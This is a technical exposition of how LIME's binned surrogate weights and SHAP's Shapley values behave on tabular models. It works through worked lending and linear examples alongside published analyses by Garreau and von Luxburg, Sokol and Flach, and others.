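Without an intercept, the surrogate must return 0 for a row with two noes. The rows with at least one "yes" have an average prediction of 0.5, and the surrogate can only get near that with positive weights. The weights therefore reflect how high the predictions are overall. A model that returned 0.5 for everyone would also produce weights of 0.375, because binarisation has reduced the lending model to that constant model.

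The explanation is the same for refusal as for approval. The probability of refusal is 0.8 for low earners, 0.5 for middle earners and 0.2 for high earners, so all four cells again average 0.5 and both weights are again +0.375. A middle income and a middle debt would therefore seem to favour approval and refusal equally. If the surrogate has an intercept, the weights for refusal always equal those for approval with the sign reversed, as they should.

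Doubling the high-income rows distorts the weights further. Without an intercept, the weights are then 0.34 for income and 0.49 for debt. The group with middle debt now has a higher average prediction because it contains more high earners, and this raises the weight of debt.

LIME's surrogate has an intercept, the w_0 in its formula. A fragment of user-modified LIME code in Lightrun's *Why use SVD in Ridge Regression?* also fits an intercept, at least when choosing features. The figures with an intercept are therefore the relevant ones for LIME, and those without one are mainly a warning to people who build their own explainers.

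### Do the rows with two noes affect only the intercept?

According to Sokol and Flach, rows coded (0, 0) cannot contribute to the feature weights, "just the intercept", because z_1 and z_2 are both zero for such rows and the surrogate's output is only β_0.

For a surrogate without an intercept, these rows indeed have no influence on the weights. The surrogate returns 0 for them whatever the weights are, so they add a fixed amount to the error. But with an intercept the claim is false, as a small change to the lending model shows. Let the model predict 0.15 more for each of the four applicants with two noes, who sit in the corners of the original table. Their average rises from 0.5 to 0.65 and everyone else's prediction stays the same. The average over all nine rows rises to about 0.567, while ȳ_I and ȳ_D stay at 0.5. The solution is now

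β_0 ≈ 0.633, β_1 = −0.1, β_2 = −0.1.

Both weights have moved, even though no prediction has changed for any applicant who shares the explained applicant's income bin or debt bin.

Sokol and Flach's equation is correct, but their interpretation of it is mistaken because β_0 is part of the surrogate's output for every row. When the corner rows raise the intercept, the output rises for all the other rows too, so the weights must fall to compensate. The formula for β_1 also shows this, since it contains both m_00 and w_00.

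The compensation is also imperfect. The surrogate now returns about 0.43 for the explained applicant, while the model still predicts 0.5, so the rows least like the applicant have made the surrogate less accurate on the row it is supposed to explain. How a sampler handles rows that differ in every column therefore matters, although the claim might suggest otherwise.

### Counts matter even when the representation is faithful

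In the lending example, the counts matter because they determine what a "no" means. A perfectly faithful representation removes that problem, but the weights can still depend on the sample.

The earlier job-or-mortgage model returns 0.8 for applicants with exactly one of the two and 0.2 for everyone else. In this example, the explained applicant has both, and half of the people in the sample with a mortgage have a job, as do half of those without one. Having a job raises the prediction by 0.6 for people without a mortgage and lowers it by 0.6 for people with one. The weight of a job is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = +0.36 if 80% of the sample has no mortgage, and −0.36 if 80% has one.

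Least-squares regression on ordinary data behaves the same way. *Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) shows that the weights depend on how the input rows are distributed if and only if the true relationship is not linear in the inputs. This dependence does not require random noise in the outcomes. In the paper's example, two sets of five points from the same noiseless curve give different fitted lines, but the lines coincide if the points come from a straight line. A black box that always returns the same output for the same row is an example of this noiseless case. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) also states that "it matters where the regressors fall" once the model is wrong and the inputs, or regressors, are random.

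Buja and colleagues conclude that two studies with the same inputs, outcome and method can produce different weights without contradicting each other. The same is true of two explainers that use the same bins but sample differently around the same applicant.

The sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016) by Buja, Berk and colleagues, uses this observation to define a fitted quantity as "well-specified" if it does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. This suggests a check for explanations that needs no new queries to the black box, which is to refit the surrogate a few times with some of the rows counted double and see whether the weights change. The default features for the lending example would fail, since the sign of the income weight flips. The earlier surrogate with one question per boundary would pass, because a surrogate that matches the model exactly has the same weights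 for any mix of rows.

Passing the check is weaker evidence when the sample covers a narrow range. Buja and colleagues note that a linear model is more likely to look correct over a short stretch of a curve. Similarly, if a sample around an applicant earning 58 thousand contains no low incomes, every "no" means 0.8, and recounting the rows doesn't change the weight of −0.3. The check therefore cannot detect that low earners are missing.

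### Why more than three bins add little

Sokol and Flach present their advice to use no more than three bins per column as a by-product of the manipulation example, but it can be justified more directly. A boundary between two bins that both mean "no" changes nobody's answer, so it doesn't change the four counts or the averages and cannot change the weights. Removing such boundaries leaves three ranges for a value in the middle of a column (below the applicant's bin, the bin itself and above it) and two for a value in the lowest or highest bin.

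The argument treats the rows as fixed, so an extra bin boundary can still have an effect through LIME's sampling. The argument also applies to only one explained row at a time. A single set of bins for all applicants may need more than three bins per column, because applicants with incomes of 20 thousand and 90 thousand need different boundaries.

In their 2020 preprint, Sokol and Flach described the other bins as irrelevant. The 2024 version qualifies this by attributing the result solely to how binarisation merges the bins. Extra boundaries can matter again if one feature can cover several bins, as Sokol and Flach propose.

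Suppose a model predicts the probability of a traffic jam as 0.2 in the early morning, 0.6 in the morning rush, 0.2 at midday and 0.6 in the evening rush, and the sample has equally many rows from each period. For a trip in the morning rush, the default rule groups the other three periods together. Their average prediction is about 0.33, so the weight is about 0.27, and it would be smaller if the sample had more evening trips. Moving the boundary between midday and evening doesn't change the weight, because both periods are in the same group.

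If "yes" instead covers both rush hours, the feature means "during a rush hour". Its weight is 0.4 for any mix of rows that includes both answers, and the surrogate matches the model exactly. This rule needs the fourth bin, because with three bins the explainer could not separate midday from the evening rush.

A single yes-or-no feature cannot faithfully explain the prediction for the middle-income applicant, however the bins are merged, because its two values cannot distinguish three different predictions. With one feature per bin boundary, each additional bin adds a weight, which is useful only if the model treats that range differently.

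### The question that the weight answers

With an intercept, the weight of income measures how much higher the average prediction is inside the applicant's income bin than outside it, among sampled rows with the same binary value for debt. A weight of −0.1 in the sample with extra high earners accurately describes that sample, but it misleads readers who take it to mean that the applicant's income counted against them or that the model makes little use of income.

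This is the right question for some purposes, as in the earlier blood pressure example, provided the rows represent a real population. An explanation could make the comparison clear by briefly stating the alternative, for example "compared with other incomes, two thirds of which were above 60 thousand".

The least-squares weight averages the effect of the income bin over debt groups, and of two equally large groups, the one split more evenly between rows inside and outside the bin counts more. Suppose a sample has 50 rows with middle debt, 25 of them in the applicant's income bin, and 50 rows with other debts, only 5 of them in that bin. In the modified model with the raised corner predictions, being in the bin makes no difference in the first group and lowers the average prediction by 0.15 in the second. A plain average of the two effects would be −0.075, but the least-squares weight is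 −0.04 because the first group counts almost three times as much as the second.

Słoczyński (2018), in *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous*, describes the same imbalance by dividing the weight between the effect for the rows with a "yes" and the effect for the rows with a "no". He shows that the smaller group's effect tends to get more weight. In the example, the effect for the 30 rows inside the income bin gets about 79% of the weight. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) reports that when 13% of job adverts are for remote work, the effect for those adverts gets 81% of the weight.

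Economists usually see this as a defect because they want an average over everyone. It is less of a problem for a local explanation, and may even be an advantage, because the "yes" rows are the ones that resemble the applicant. It disappears when the explainer draws columns independently, since every debt group then has the same share of "yes" rows and the least-squares weight equals the plain average.

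For samples in which the columns depend on each other, Hazlett and Shinkre recommend fitting one linear model to the "yes" rows and another to the "no" rows, then averaging the difference between their outputs over the whole sample. In the example this gives the plain average of −0.075. An explainer could do this without extra queries, though its estimates would be somewhat noisier. The method would not help with the original lending model, because the "no" rows would still contain low and high earners in an arbitrary proportion set by the sampler.

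## What has been proved about LIME's default method for tables

The weights of a linear surrogate depend on which rows are sampled. Because LIME samples rows by a fixed procedure, we can calculate the weights that the surrogate approaches as the sample grows. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) calculated these weights in *Explaining the Explainer* for a simplified version of LIME and a linear black box. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, their longer follow-up, stays close to the default software and covers almost any black box.

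### What each analysis assumes

| | *Explaining the Explainer* | *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial rows | Values from one bell curve per column | A random bin in each column, then a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges |
| Bins | Quantiles of that bell curve | Any boundaries, with p bins per column |
| Closeness | Distance between the actual values | Number of columns with a "no" |
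| Black box | Linear | Any model with bounded output |

Both analyses sample the columns independently, treat every column as numerical and omit the ridge penalty. The second also requires the explained row to lie within the range of the bins and omits LIME's optional step of selecting a few features before the fit. It samples every bin with equal probability, which matches the software when each bin holds the same share of the training rows.

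Leaving out the penalty makes little difference at the default settings. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times on a linear model, with 5,000 artificial rows per run. The weights looked the same with the default penalty of 1 as with none, and only a penalty of 1,000 visibly shrank them.

### The weights that LIME approaches

The default closeness weight of a row with k "no" answers is

π = exp(−k/(2ν²)),

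where ν is the bandwidth. A large bandwidth makes all rows count almost equally, and a small one makes nearly everything depend on the rows with the fewest noes. For d columns and a black box f, the main theorem of *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives the limiting weight of column j as

β_j = c^(−d) · pc/(pc − 1) · (pc E[π z_j f(x)] − E[π f(x)]),

with c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p) exp(−1/(2ν²)). E stands for the average over LIME's artificial rows.

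This is simpler than it looks. The average closeness weight is c^d, and the rows with a "yes" for column j hold a share 1/(pc) of the total. Substituting these values turns the formula into

β_j = (average prediction over rows with a "yes" for column j) − (average prediction over rows with a "no"),

where both averages count each row by its closeness weight. The result is this simple because LIME draws the columns independently.

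When two models are added together, their limiting weights add too, so a random forest's weights are the averages of its trees' weights. Small changes to a model's predictions also have small effects on the weights. If no prediction changes by more than 0.01, neither of the two average predictions that determine a weight can change by more than 0.01, so no weight can change by more than 0.02.

The result is simplest for an additive model, which computes a separate contribution f_j(x_j) from each column and adds them up. The weight of column j is then the average of f_j in the explained row's bin minus its average over the other bins. The other columns drop out, and so does the bandwidth. For a linear model with slope a_j, this becomes

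β_j = a_j · 1/(p − 1) · Σ_b (m_j* − m_jb),

where m_jb is the mean of the artificial values in bin b and m_j* is the mean in the explained row's bin.

The theorem also gives a number of rows that guarantees a given accuracy, but that number is far too large to be useful. With ten columns, four bins and predictions between −1 and 1, the bound requires about 10^20 rows to bring the whole list of weights within 0.1 of its limit with 95% probability. LIME uses 5,000 rows by default. The evidence that the limits apply to ordinary explanations therefore comes from experiments. For linear models with 10 and 20 columns, the average weights over 100 runs at the default sample size closely matched the formula.

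### A straight line seen through four bins

Suppose the black box returns the value of one column, f(x) = x, and x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table may have other columns, but LIME draws them independently and the model ignores them. The quartile bins have boundaries at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

| Explained row's bin | Mean prediction inside | Mean prediction outside | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
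| 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.625 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.542 | −0.17 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.458 | +0.17 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.875 | 0.375 | +0.5 |

The linear formula gives the same numbers. For the lowest bin, the differences between its mean and the four bin means are 0, −0.25, −0.5 and −0.75. They sum to −1.5, and dividing by p − 1 = 3 gives −0.5.

The weight changes sign at the median, although the model's slope is 1 everywhere. A row at 0.49 gets a weight of −0.17 and a row at 0.51 gets +0.17, although their predictions differ by only 0.02.

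Each weight correctly shows whether the prediction is higher in this range than elsewhere. Values between 0.25 and 0.5 do go with a lower prediction than other values in the column. But the weight is misleading as a guide to what would happen if the value rose slightly, because the prediction would go up for every row in the table, including those with a red bar.

The size of the weight is just as poor a guide to how strongly the model uses a column. For example, if the model is f(x) = x_1 + 0.5x_2 and both columns are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a row in the second quarter of x_1 and the top quarter of x_2 gets weights of −0.17 and +0.25. x_2 therefore appears more important, even though its slope is half that of x_1.

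Fitting LIME's surrogate without bins gives a slope, which Patel notes is per standard deviation of the training data. In this example the standard deviation is about 0.29, so every row would get a weight of +0.29. Patel turned binning off to measure the effect of binning age, because LIME's default would have binned age in the comparison version too.

#### How a fifth bin can erase every column

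With five bins instead of four, a row at 0.5 falls in the middle bin, between 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.5 both inside and outside that bin, so the weight is zero regardless of the slope.

Garreau and von Luxburg showed this with a linear model of ten columns, each spread evenly between −10 and 10. They explained one row near the centre of every column twice with the same model, changing only the number of bins. With four bins the weights were clearly different from zero, but with five all were about zero. They consider this a flaw because changing the bins should not remove a meaningful feature from an explanation.

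For a linear model, LIME's weights are proportional to the model's slopes, but only when comparing different slopes for the same column, bins and row. The constant that multiplies the slope can be negative or zero, and it changes between columns and between bins. So although this proportionality is counted among LIME's strengths, it does not justify ranking columns by their weights or inferring the direction of an effect from a weight's sign.

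### How the measure of closeness changes the answer

In *Explaining the Explainer*, closeness depends on the distance between a sampled row x and the explained row x*:

π = exp(−‖x − x*‖²/(2ν²)).

Consider a column with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Multiplying its bell curve by a closeness curve centred on the explained value x*_j gives another bell curve, with

mean μ̃ = (ν²μ + σ²x*_j)/(ν² + σ²) and variance σ̃² = ν²σ²/(ν² + σ²).

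The limiting weight for a linear black box with slope a_j is

β_j = −a_j θ_j / (α_j(1 − α_j)).

α_j is the share of the new curve that lies inside the explained bin. To get θ_j, one subtracts the curve's height at the bin's lower edge from its height at the upper edge and multiplies the result by σ̃². The coefficient again equals the slope times the difference between the mean inside the bin and the mean outside it, but both means now depend on the bandwidth.

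The weight vanishes when the new curve is equally high at both edges, which happens when its centre μ̃ is at the middle of the bin. If the bin runs from q₋ to q₊, this occurs at

ν² = σ²(2x*_j − q₋ − q₊)/(q₋ + q₊ − 2μ),

provided that the right-hand side is positive. The bin must therefore have two finite edges, and the explained value must be in the half further from the column's mean.

For example, take a column with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and slope 1. An explained value of 0.5 falls in the quartile bin from 0 to 0.67.

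| Bandwidth ν | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.27 |
| 0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.13 |
| Very large | +0.43 |

With a narrow bandwidth, most of the rows outside the bin that have significant weight are just above it, so the outside mean is higher. With a wide bandwidth, the many rows below 0 lower the outside mean. Neither bandwidth gives the slope of 1.

Garreau and von Luxburg saw the same effect in simulation. Their black box was 10x_1 − 10x_2 in a table of ten columns. With a bandwidth of 1 and 10,000 artificial rows, the weights were about 11.4 for the first column and −4.1 for the second, although the slopes are equally steep. The eight unused columns got weights near zero. When they reduced the bandwidth to 0.53, the second column's weight vanished, while the first column's stayed clearly non-zero.

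#### Why the default version does not share this problem

The distance in *Explaining the Explainer* does not behave like the software's count of noes, although the paper describes it as a smoothed version with the same behaviour. The later paper shows this, because its formula for linear models does not contain the bandwidth. When closeness depends on the count, every "no" in a column lowers a row's weight by the same factor, which changes the total weight of the "no" rows but not the column's average value among them.

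The measure of closeness must be responsible for the difference, because the newer formula holds for any means and spreads, including identical ones. This rules out the reason Garreau and von Luxburg suggest, that the earlier analysis used one mean and one spread for all bins. In later criticism, *Regional Explanations* repeats the finding that a parameter can make an important column's weight vanish, without noting that for linear models this applies only to the simplified version. In the default version, the number of bins can have this effect instead.

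#### Where the bandwidth still matters

The bandwidth cancels only if the columns contribute separately. Suppose a model has two columns with four bins each. It predicts 0.8 when exactly one column is in its lowest bin and 0.2 otherwise. The explained row is in the lowest bin of both. Among rows with a "yes" for the second column, a "yes" for the first lowers the prediction by 0.6. Among rows with a "no" for the second, it raises the prediction by 0.6. Writing w = exp(−1/(2ν²)), the weight of the first column is

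β_1 = −0.6(1 − 3w)/(1 + 3w).

It is close to −0.6 for a very narrow bandwidth, zero at about 0.67 and +0.3 when all rows count equally. LIME's default bandwidth, 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, gives +0.19. (*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* puts the default slightly higher, at the square root of 0.75d, but its proofs hold for any bandwidth.)

The sign of one column's weight also changed when Garreau and von Luxburg varied the bandwidth for a smooth model trained on wine data. They recommend large bandwidths, partly for this reason, and consider the default satisfactory.

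They also state that every weight tends to zero as the bandwidth shrinks, which contradicts their linear formula. According to the general theorem, the weight for column j instead approaches the average prediction in the explained cell minus the average over cells that differ from it only in that column, which is −0.6 in the example above. Their plotted weights do fall to zero, but those runs included the ridge penalty, which probably shrinks them to zero once almost every sampled row has a negligible closeness weight.

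### One explanation for everybody in a cell

In the default method, the limiting weights depend only on which bins the explained row falls into. Any two rows in the same cell have the same artificial rows, yes-or-no answers and closeness weights. They therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, whatever the black box predicts for them.

Garreau and von Luxburg checked this by explaining the prediction for one wine, then the predictions for other points drawn from the same bins. The new explanations were indistinguishable from repeated explanations of the original wine.

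This does not hold when closeness depends on distance. In the earlier example with a bandwidth of 0.3, an explained value of 0.5 gets a weight of −0.27, but a value of 0.1 in the same bin gets +0.39 because most of its close neighbours outside the bin are below it. The version based on distance can therefore fail by giving opposite signs to two rows in one bin, whereas the default fails by giving opposite signs to rows just either side of the median.

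One benefit of sharing an explanation within a cell is that a slight change to an applicant's record usually doesn't change the explanation. But a slight change that crosses a cell boundary can change it sharply. For f(x) = x, moving x from 0.24 to 0.26 cuts the size of the weight from 0.5 to 0.17. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that such jumps could explain some of the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reported in 2018.

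The surrogate also gives every row in a cell the same prediction. If the model is additive, this is the model's average prediction in the cell, so the rows at 0.26 and 0.49 both get 0.375. *Explaining the Explainer* similarly shows that, in its own version of LIME, the surrogate's prediction for the explained row generally differs from the black box's by an amount that does not shrink as the sample grows. In 100 repetitions with the black box 10x_1 − 10x_2, the errors clustered around the non-zero value that the theory predicts.

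Garreau and von Luxburg point out that readers who care about the exact value can use more bins. This makes the cells smaller and brings the surrogate's prediction closer to the model's, but the sign problem remains. With 100 bins, the weight for f(x) = x is within about 0.01 of x − 0.5. It follows the row's position precisely but still changes sign at the median, and it gives no more information about the slope than it did with fewer bins.

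### Regions that are far away but share a bin

A decision tree divides the feature space into rectangles and returns one value in each. LIME's limiting weights are linear in the model, so the tree's weights can be computed from those of models that return 1 inside a single rectangle A and 0 elsewhere. If A crosses a bin boundary, it is first cut into pieces that each fit into one box of LIME's grid.

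Let I(A) be the share of the artificial rows in A's box that fall inside A, and let k be the number of columns in which the explained row is in a different bin from A. With w as before, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that

- β_j = I(A) w^k/(pc)^(d−1) if the explained row is in the same bin as A in column j,
- β_j = −I(A) w^(k−1)/((p − 1)(pc)^(d−1)) if it is not.

Each weight for the whole tree is the sum of these terms over the tree's rectangles, with each term multiplied by the value the tree returns in that rectangle. The same formula covers a random forest, whose trees together divide the table into smaller rectangles.

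The value of k depends only on how many columns differ, so a neighbouring bin counts as being as far away as the most distant one. Suppose there are two columns with four bins each, and A fills the box where both columns are in their lowest bin. At the default bandwidth, the weights are as follows.

| Explained row | Weight of column 1 | Weight of column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest bin in both columns | +0.34 | +0.34 |
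| Lowest in column 1, second in column 2 | +0.22 | −0.11 |
| Lowest in column 1, highest in column 2 | +0.22 | −0.11 |

In the last line of the table, the model returns 0 for the explained row and everything near it, yet column 1 still gets almost two thirds of the weight it has inside A. This weight accurately reflects a difference in averages, because rows in the lowest bin of column 1 have a higher average prediction than other rows. But it is a strange result for a method meant to give local explanations, since no small change to the explained row would affect its prediction.

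Garreau and von Luxburg found this artefact with a tree trained on a two-dimensional surface with one bump. They used LIME to explain a row near the bump and two rows far from it that shared its bin in the first column, and all three got a high weight for that column. Models that sum Gaussian kernels, which are smooth bumps centred on certain points, gave the same pattern. For trees of depth three, the formula's predictions agreed with 100 runs of LIME, so the artefacts follow from the method and are not sampling noise.

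They expect such alignments to matter less in tables with many columns, where a row is less likely to share bins with any one bump. They also suggest measuring closeness with more than the yes-or-no answers, which would let LIME discount distant bins more than neighbouring ones. The measure in their first paper already does this, but its bandwidth can make a linear model's weight zero.

### Whether an ignored column gets zero weight

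Garreau and von Luxburg prove that if a bounded black-box model never uses a column, that column's limiting weight in the default method is exactly zero, however the other columns interact. This holds because LIME draws the columns independently. Whether the unused column has a "yes" or a "no", the rest of the row follows the same distribution and keeps the same relative closeness weights, so the two average predictions are equal. In their test on the wine data, LIME gave near-zero weights to all six columns that the model left out.

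The proof does not hold if the sampler keeps the correlations in the data. Sampling this way gave debt a weight in the previous section, even though the lending model ignores debt.

A column can also get a weight of zero when the model does use it, as both the lending example and the row in the middle of five bins show.

It also covers only columns that the model uses nowhere. *Regional Explanations* asks for more, that a column should get no weight if it plays no part near the explained row. Its test case is a model that switches between two formulas:

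f(x) = a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 if x_6 is negative, and a_3x_3 + a_4x_4 if x_6 is positive.

For a row with a negative x_6, the model uses only the first formula, so a small change to x_3 does not change the prediction. But LIME also samples rows with positive x_6. If the median of x_6 is 0 and the table has six columns, the default settings give these positive rows about 48% of the total closeness weight. Column 3's coefficient in the explanation is therefore about 48% of what it would be if the model used a_3x_3 for every row.

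## Shapley values with absent features and encoded columns

LIME's bins make its weights change sign at the median and jump between neighbouring rows. SHAP, the family of methods that estimate Shapley values, needs no bins. It also describes a row in ones and zeros, but a 1 means a column keeps its exact value from the explained row, and a 0 means the column is absent. Absent columns are difficult to handle because a lending model, for example, has no obvious way to make a prediction without an income.

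### How SHAP scores a list of ones and zeros

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define SHAP with a map h that turns each list of ones and zeros back into an input. A list of all ones gives the explained row, and each zero marks a column as absent and leaves it blank. Since most models cannot accept arbitrary patterns of blanks, they replace the prediction for the incomplete row with an average prediction over complete rows.

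LIME's map φ takes every sampled row to a code, whereas SHAP only goes from codes to rows. Only the explained row therefore needs a code, and there are no cells. SHAP instead loses information by averaging over the rows that supply values for the absent features.

Let v(S) be the average prediction when the columns in the set S are present. To calculate Shapley values, we start with every column absent, add the columns one at a time, and record how much v changes when each one arrives. A column's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For two columns, the value of the first is

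φ_1 = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

With d columns, the Shapley value of column j weights the change from adding j to a set of k other columns by k!(d − k − 1)!/d!. The Shapley values of all columns add up to the prediction for the explained row minus v(∅). LIME doesn't guarantee that its surrogate matches the prediction. When the lending model had an extra step, LIME's surrogate returned about 0.53 for an applicant whose prediction was 0.7, whereas SHAP's values and v(∅) would add up to exactly 0.7.

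A table with ten columns has 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets, and each further column doubles the number. KernelSHAP therefore samples sets and fits a linear model to their v(S), much as LIME fits its surrogate. A set with k columns present gets the weight

(d − 1)/[C(d, k) k(d − k)],

where C(d, k) is the number of sets of that size. With ten columns, a set with one or nine columns present counts 70 times as much as a set with five. LIME's weights only fall as more columns differ from the explained row.

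Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only weights for a linear explanation that meet three conditions. The explanation must reproduce the prediction, features missing from the explained input must get zero weight, and a feature's weight must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof, often taken as the main argument for SHAP, treats h as given. It therefore does not determine which rows should supply values for absent features, and different choices lead to different Shapley values.

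#### Some of LIME's problems remain

In the lending example, suppose we fill in absent features with values from rows of the table. The average prediction is 0.5, and it is still 0.5 once we know that the applicant has a middle income. Income therefore gets a value of zero, as it did with LIME, because a Shapley value compares the applicant's prediction with an average, and here the two are equal. A low earner would get −0.3 and a high earner +0.3.

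For the model f(x) = x, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Shapley value is x − 0.5. A row at 0.49 gets −0.01 and a row at 0.51 gets +0.01, where LIME with four bins gave −0.17 and +0.17. The Shapley value doesn't jump at 0.5 as LIME's does, but it still shows the row's position relative to the mean and not the slope. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) derives the general rule that, for a linear model with independent columns, each Shapley value is the slope times the distance from the column's mean.

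Shapley values are not strictly local either. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, prove this for a model that switches between two formulas, like the one in *Regional Explanations*. Suppose the switching column is equally likely to select either formula. A column that appears only in the formula not used for the explained row then gets a quarter of the value it would have if the model used that formula everywhere. This is because the switching column is added after that column in half of the orders, and until the switching column is added, half of the drawn rows use the formula that contains that column.

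### Three meanings of "absent"

The simplest choice is a fixed baseline, a reference value for each column that replaces the explained row's value when the column is absent. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) uses this definition, as does DeepLIFT, an older method for neural networks whose users choose a reference value meant to be typical and uninformative.

Each code gives a single row only when a fixed baseline fills in the absent features. Even then, two codes can produce the same row if the explained row shares a value with the baseline, just as painting a uniform image segment in its own colour leaves the image unchanged. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) rules this out by assuming that different codes always give different inputs.

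A neutral baseline is also hard to find. In the lending example, the middle income gets −0.3 if the baseline is a high earner and +0.3 if it is a low earner.

Another option is to pick a complete row at random from the data and overwrite its present columns with the explained row's values. KernelSHAP usually does this with a set of background rows. The absent columns' values all come from the same row, so they fit together better than LIME's independent draws. They may still not fit the present columns. For instance, a 19-year-old can get another person's 30 years of work experience.

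With conditional draws, the explainer uses only rows that agree with the explained row on the present columns. If the age is 19, it draws the experience of other 19-year-olds. This is how Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values, but their practical methods assume independent columns and draw from all the rows.

#### A copied column

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use a small example to show how much this choice matters. The column x_1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x_2 is an exact copy of it. The model f = x_1 ignores x_2, and the row being explained is (1, 1).

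| | Draws from the data at large | Conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| Average with neither column present | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average with only x_1 present | 1 | 1 |
| Average with only x_2 present | 0.5 | 1 |
| Prediction with both present | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x_1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of x_2 | 0 | 0.25 |

The two methods differ only when x_2 is present and x_1 is absent. Draws from the whole dataset fill in x_1 regardless of x_2, so the average is 0.5. Conditional draws use only rows where x_2 is 1. In those rows x_1 is also 1, so the average is 1. With a fixed baseline of (0, 0), x_1 would get a Shapley value of 1 and x_2 would get 0.

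### The dispute over conditional draws

#### The case for drawing from the data at large

Janzing and colleagues think the conditional answer is wrong because it gives a nonzero value to a column the model never uses. Their argument depends on separating a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. A person's age and experience are related, but the model's output is caused by the numbers entered, and an engineer can change one of these without changing the others.

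In causal inference, this is called an intervention. Setting one input by hand leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, so the right average uses unconditional draws of them. If we only observe an input's value, we also learn something about the others, and their effects get mixed into the average.

Janzing and colleagues therefore prefer the calculation in SHAP's software to SHAP's formal definition. They argue that this calculation, which Lundberg and Lee present as an approximation, is correct, and that trying to improve it with conditional draws makes it worse.

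#### The case for conditional draws

In the copy example, filling in absent features with draws from the data at large credits the right column only because the model is scored on rows such as (1, 0), which never occur. The models f = x_1, f = x_2 and f = (x_1 + x_2)/2 make the same prediction for every row that can occur, yet this method gives them three different explanations. Conditional draws give all three the same explanation, 0.25 for each column.

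Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, see this as a strength of conditional draws, because models that behave identically on the data have the same effects on people. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then made a second network by training it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. With draws from the data at large, the average Shapley value of sex over the dataset fell to zero in the second network. With conditional draws, the explanations of the two networks were similar.

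In a second experiment, Frye and colleagues generated data for which they knew the right explanation in advance. The data had 10,000 rows and 20 columns. In 99% of the rows, all the columns were noisy readings of one hidden number, 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five columns were readings of the opposite number. A detector identified these outliers with 100% accuracy. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if the first five columns got the five largest Shapley values.

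With draws from the whole dataset, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional draws had a much lower error rate at every noise level. If a row with readings near 0 gets some of its columns from a row with readings near 1, the result looks like an outlier, so the explainer introduces the kind of anomaly it is meant to explain.

This is strong evidence that unrealistic rows can ruin an explanation. As a comparison of methods, the experiment favours conditional draws, because its outliers are by definition rows that break the pattern in the data. Frye and colleagues also knew the exact distribution of the rows, which nobody does for a real table.

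#### What conditional draws cost

Aas and colleagues propose several ways to estimate the conditional distribution. One assumes that the columns follow a multivariate normal distribution, which gives an exact formula for the distribution of the absent columns given the present ones. Another reuses the training rows and gives more weight to those that are close to the explained row on the present columns. The user must choose how quickly the weight falls with distance. If it hardly falls, the method is nearly the same as ordinary KernelSHAP, but if it falls very fast, a few rows carry most of the weight and the estimate becomes noisy.

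Aas and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data with three and ten columns. For a linear model with three columns, ordinary KernelSHAP did well when the columns were independent but worse than all the alternatives when the correlation was higher. They calculated the "true" values with conditional averages, so the tests can show which method estimates those averages best, but not whether they are the right averages to use.

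Hardly any two people have exactly the same income, so an explainer that searches for matching rows finds almost none. One of Amoukou and colleagues' estimators therefore divides each numerical column into ten bins and counts the rows in matching bins. Ten columns give 10^10 combinations of bins, most of them empty.

Their alternative for tree models uses the regions the tree has already formed. On simulated data with five correlated columns, its average relative error was 0.90, compared with 3.31 for TreeSHAP, a fast method for trees. But it was slower, taking just over a minute for 1,000 rows of census data, compared with about three seconds for TreeSHAP.

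#### Two different questions

Both sides calculate correctly in the copy example, but they measure different things. The values 0.5 and 0 describe how the formula uses its inputs, while 0.25 and 0.25 describe how much each column reveals about the prediction. An engineer who wants to know what will happen if a sensor fails needs draws from the data at large, provided the model behaves sensibly on the resulting rows. An auditor who suspects that other columns are standing in for sex needs to know how much sex reveals about the predictions, even if the model never receives it.

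Problems arise when readers interpret one kind of Shapley value as the other. The conditional value of x_2 is not evidence that the model uses x_2, and a value of zero for a column, computed from unconditional draws, does not show that the column is unrelated to the predictions.

### Models that can run without a column

If a model accepts blanks, the explainer can leave income blank instead of drawing values for it, but the model treats the blank as another input, and its prediction depends on which people had blanks in the training data. Suppose the lending model has learned that applicants who leave income blank usually earn little, so it predicts 0.2 for them. Income then gets a value of +0.3 for the middle-income applicant, the same as when the baseline is a low earner. If the training data had no blanks, the prediction depends on the software's rule for handling them, a rule that was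 not tested on any training example.

One can also train a new model without the absent column. Lundberg and Lee describe an older method, Shapley regression values, that retrains the model on every subset of the columns. Frye and colleagues did this for a table with ten yes-or-no columns about drug use, training 1,024 random forests to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They calculated Shapley values from the accuracy of these forests. These values agreed with the conditional Shapley values, averaged over the data, for the single forest trained on all ten columns, but not with the values found by drawing absent columns independently of the present ones.

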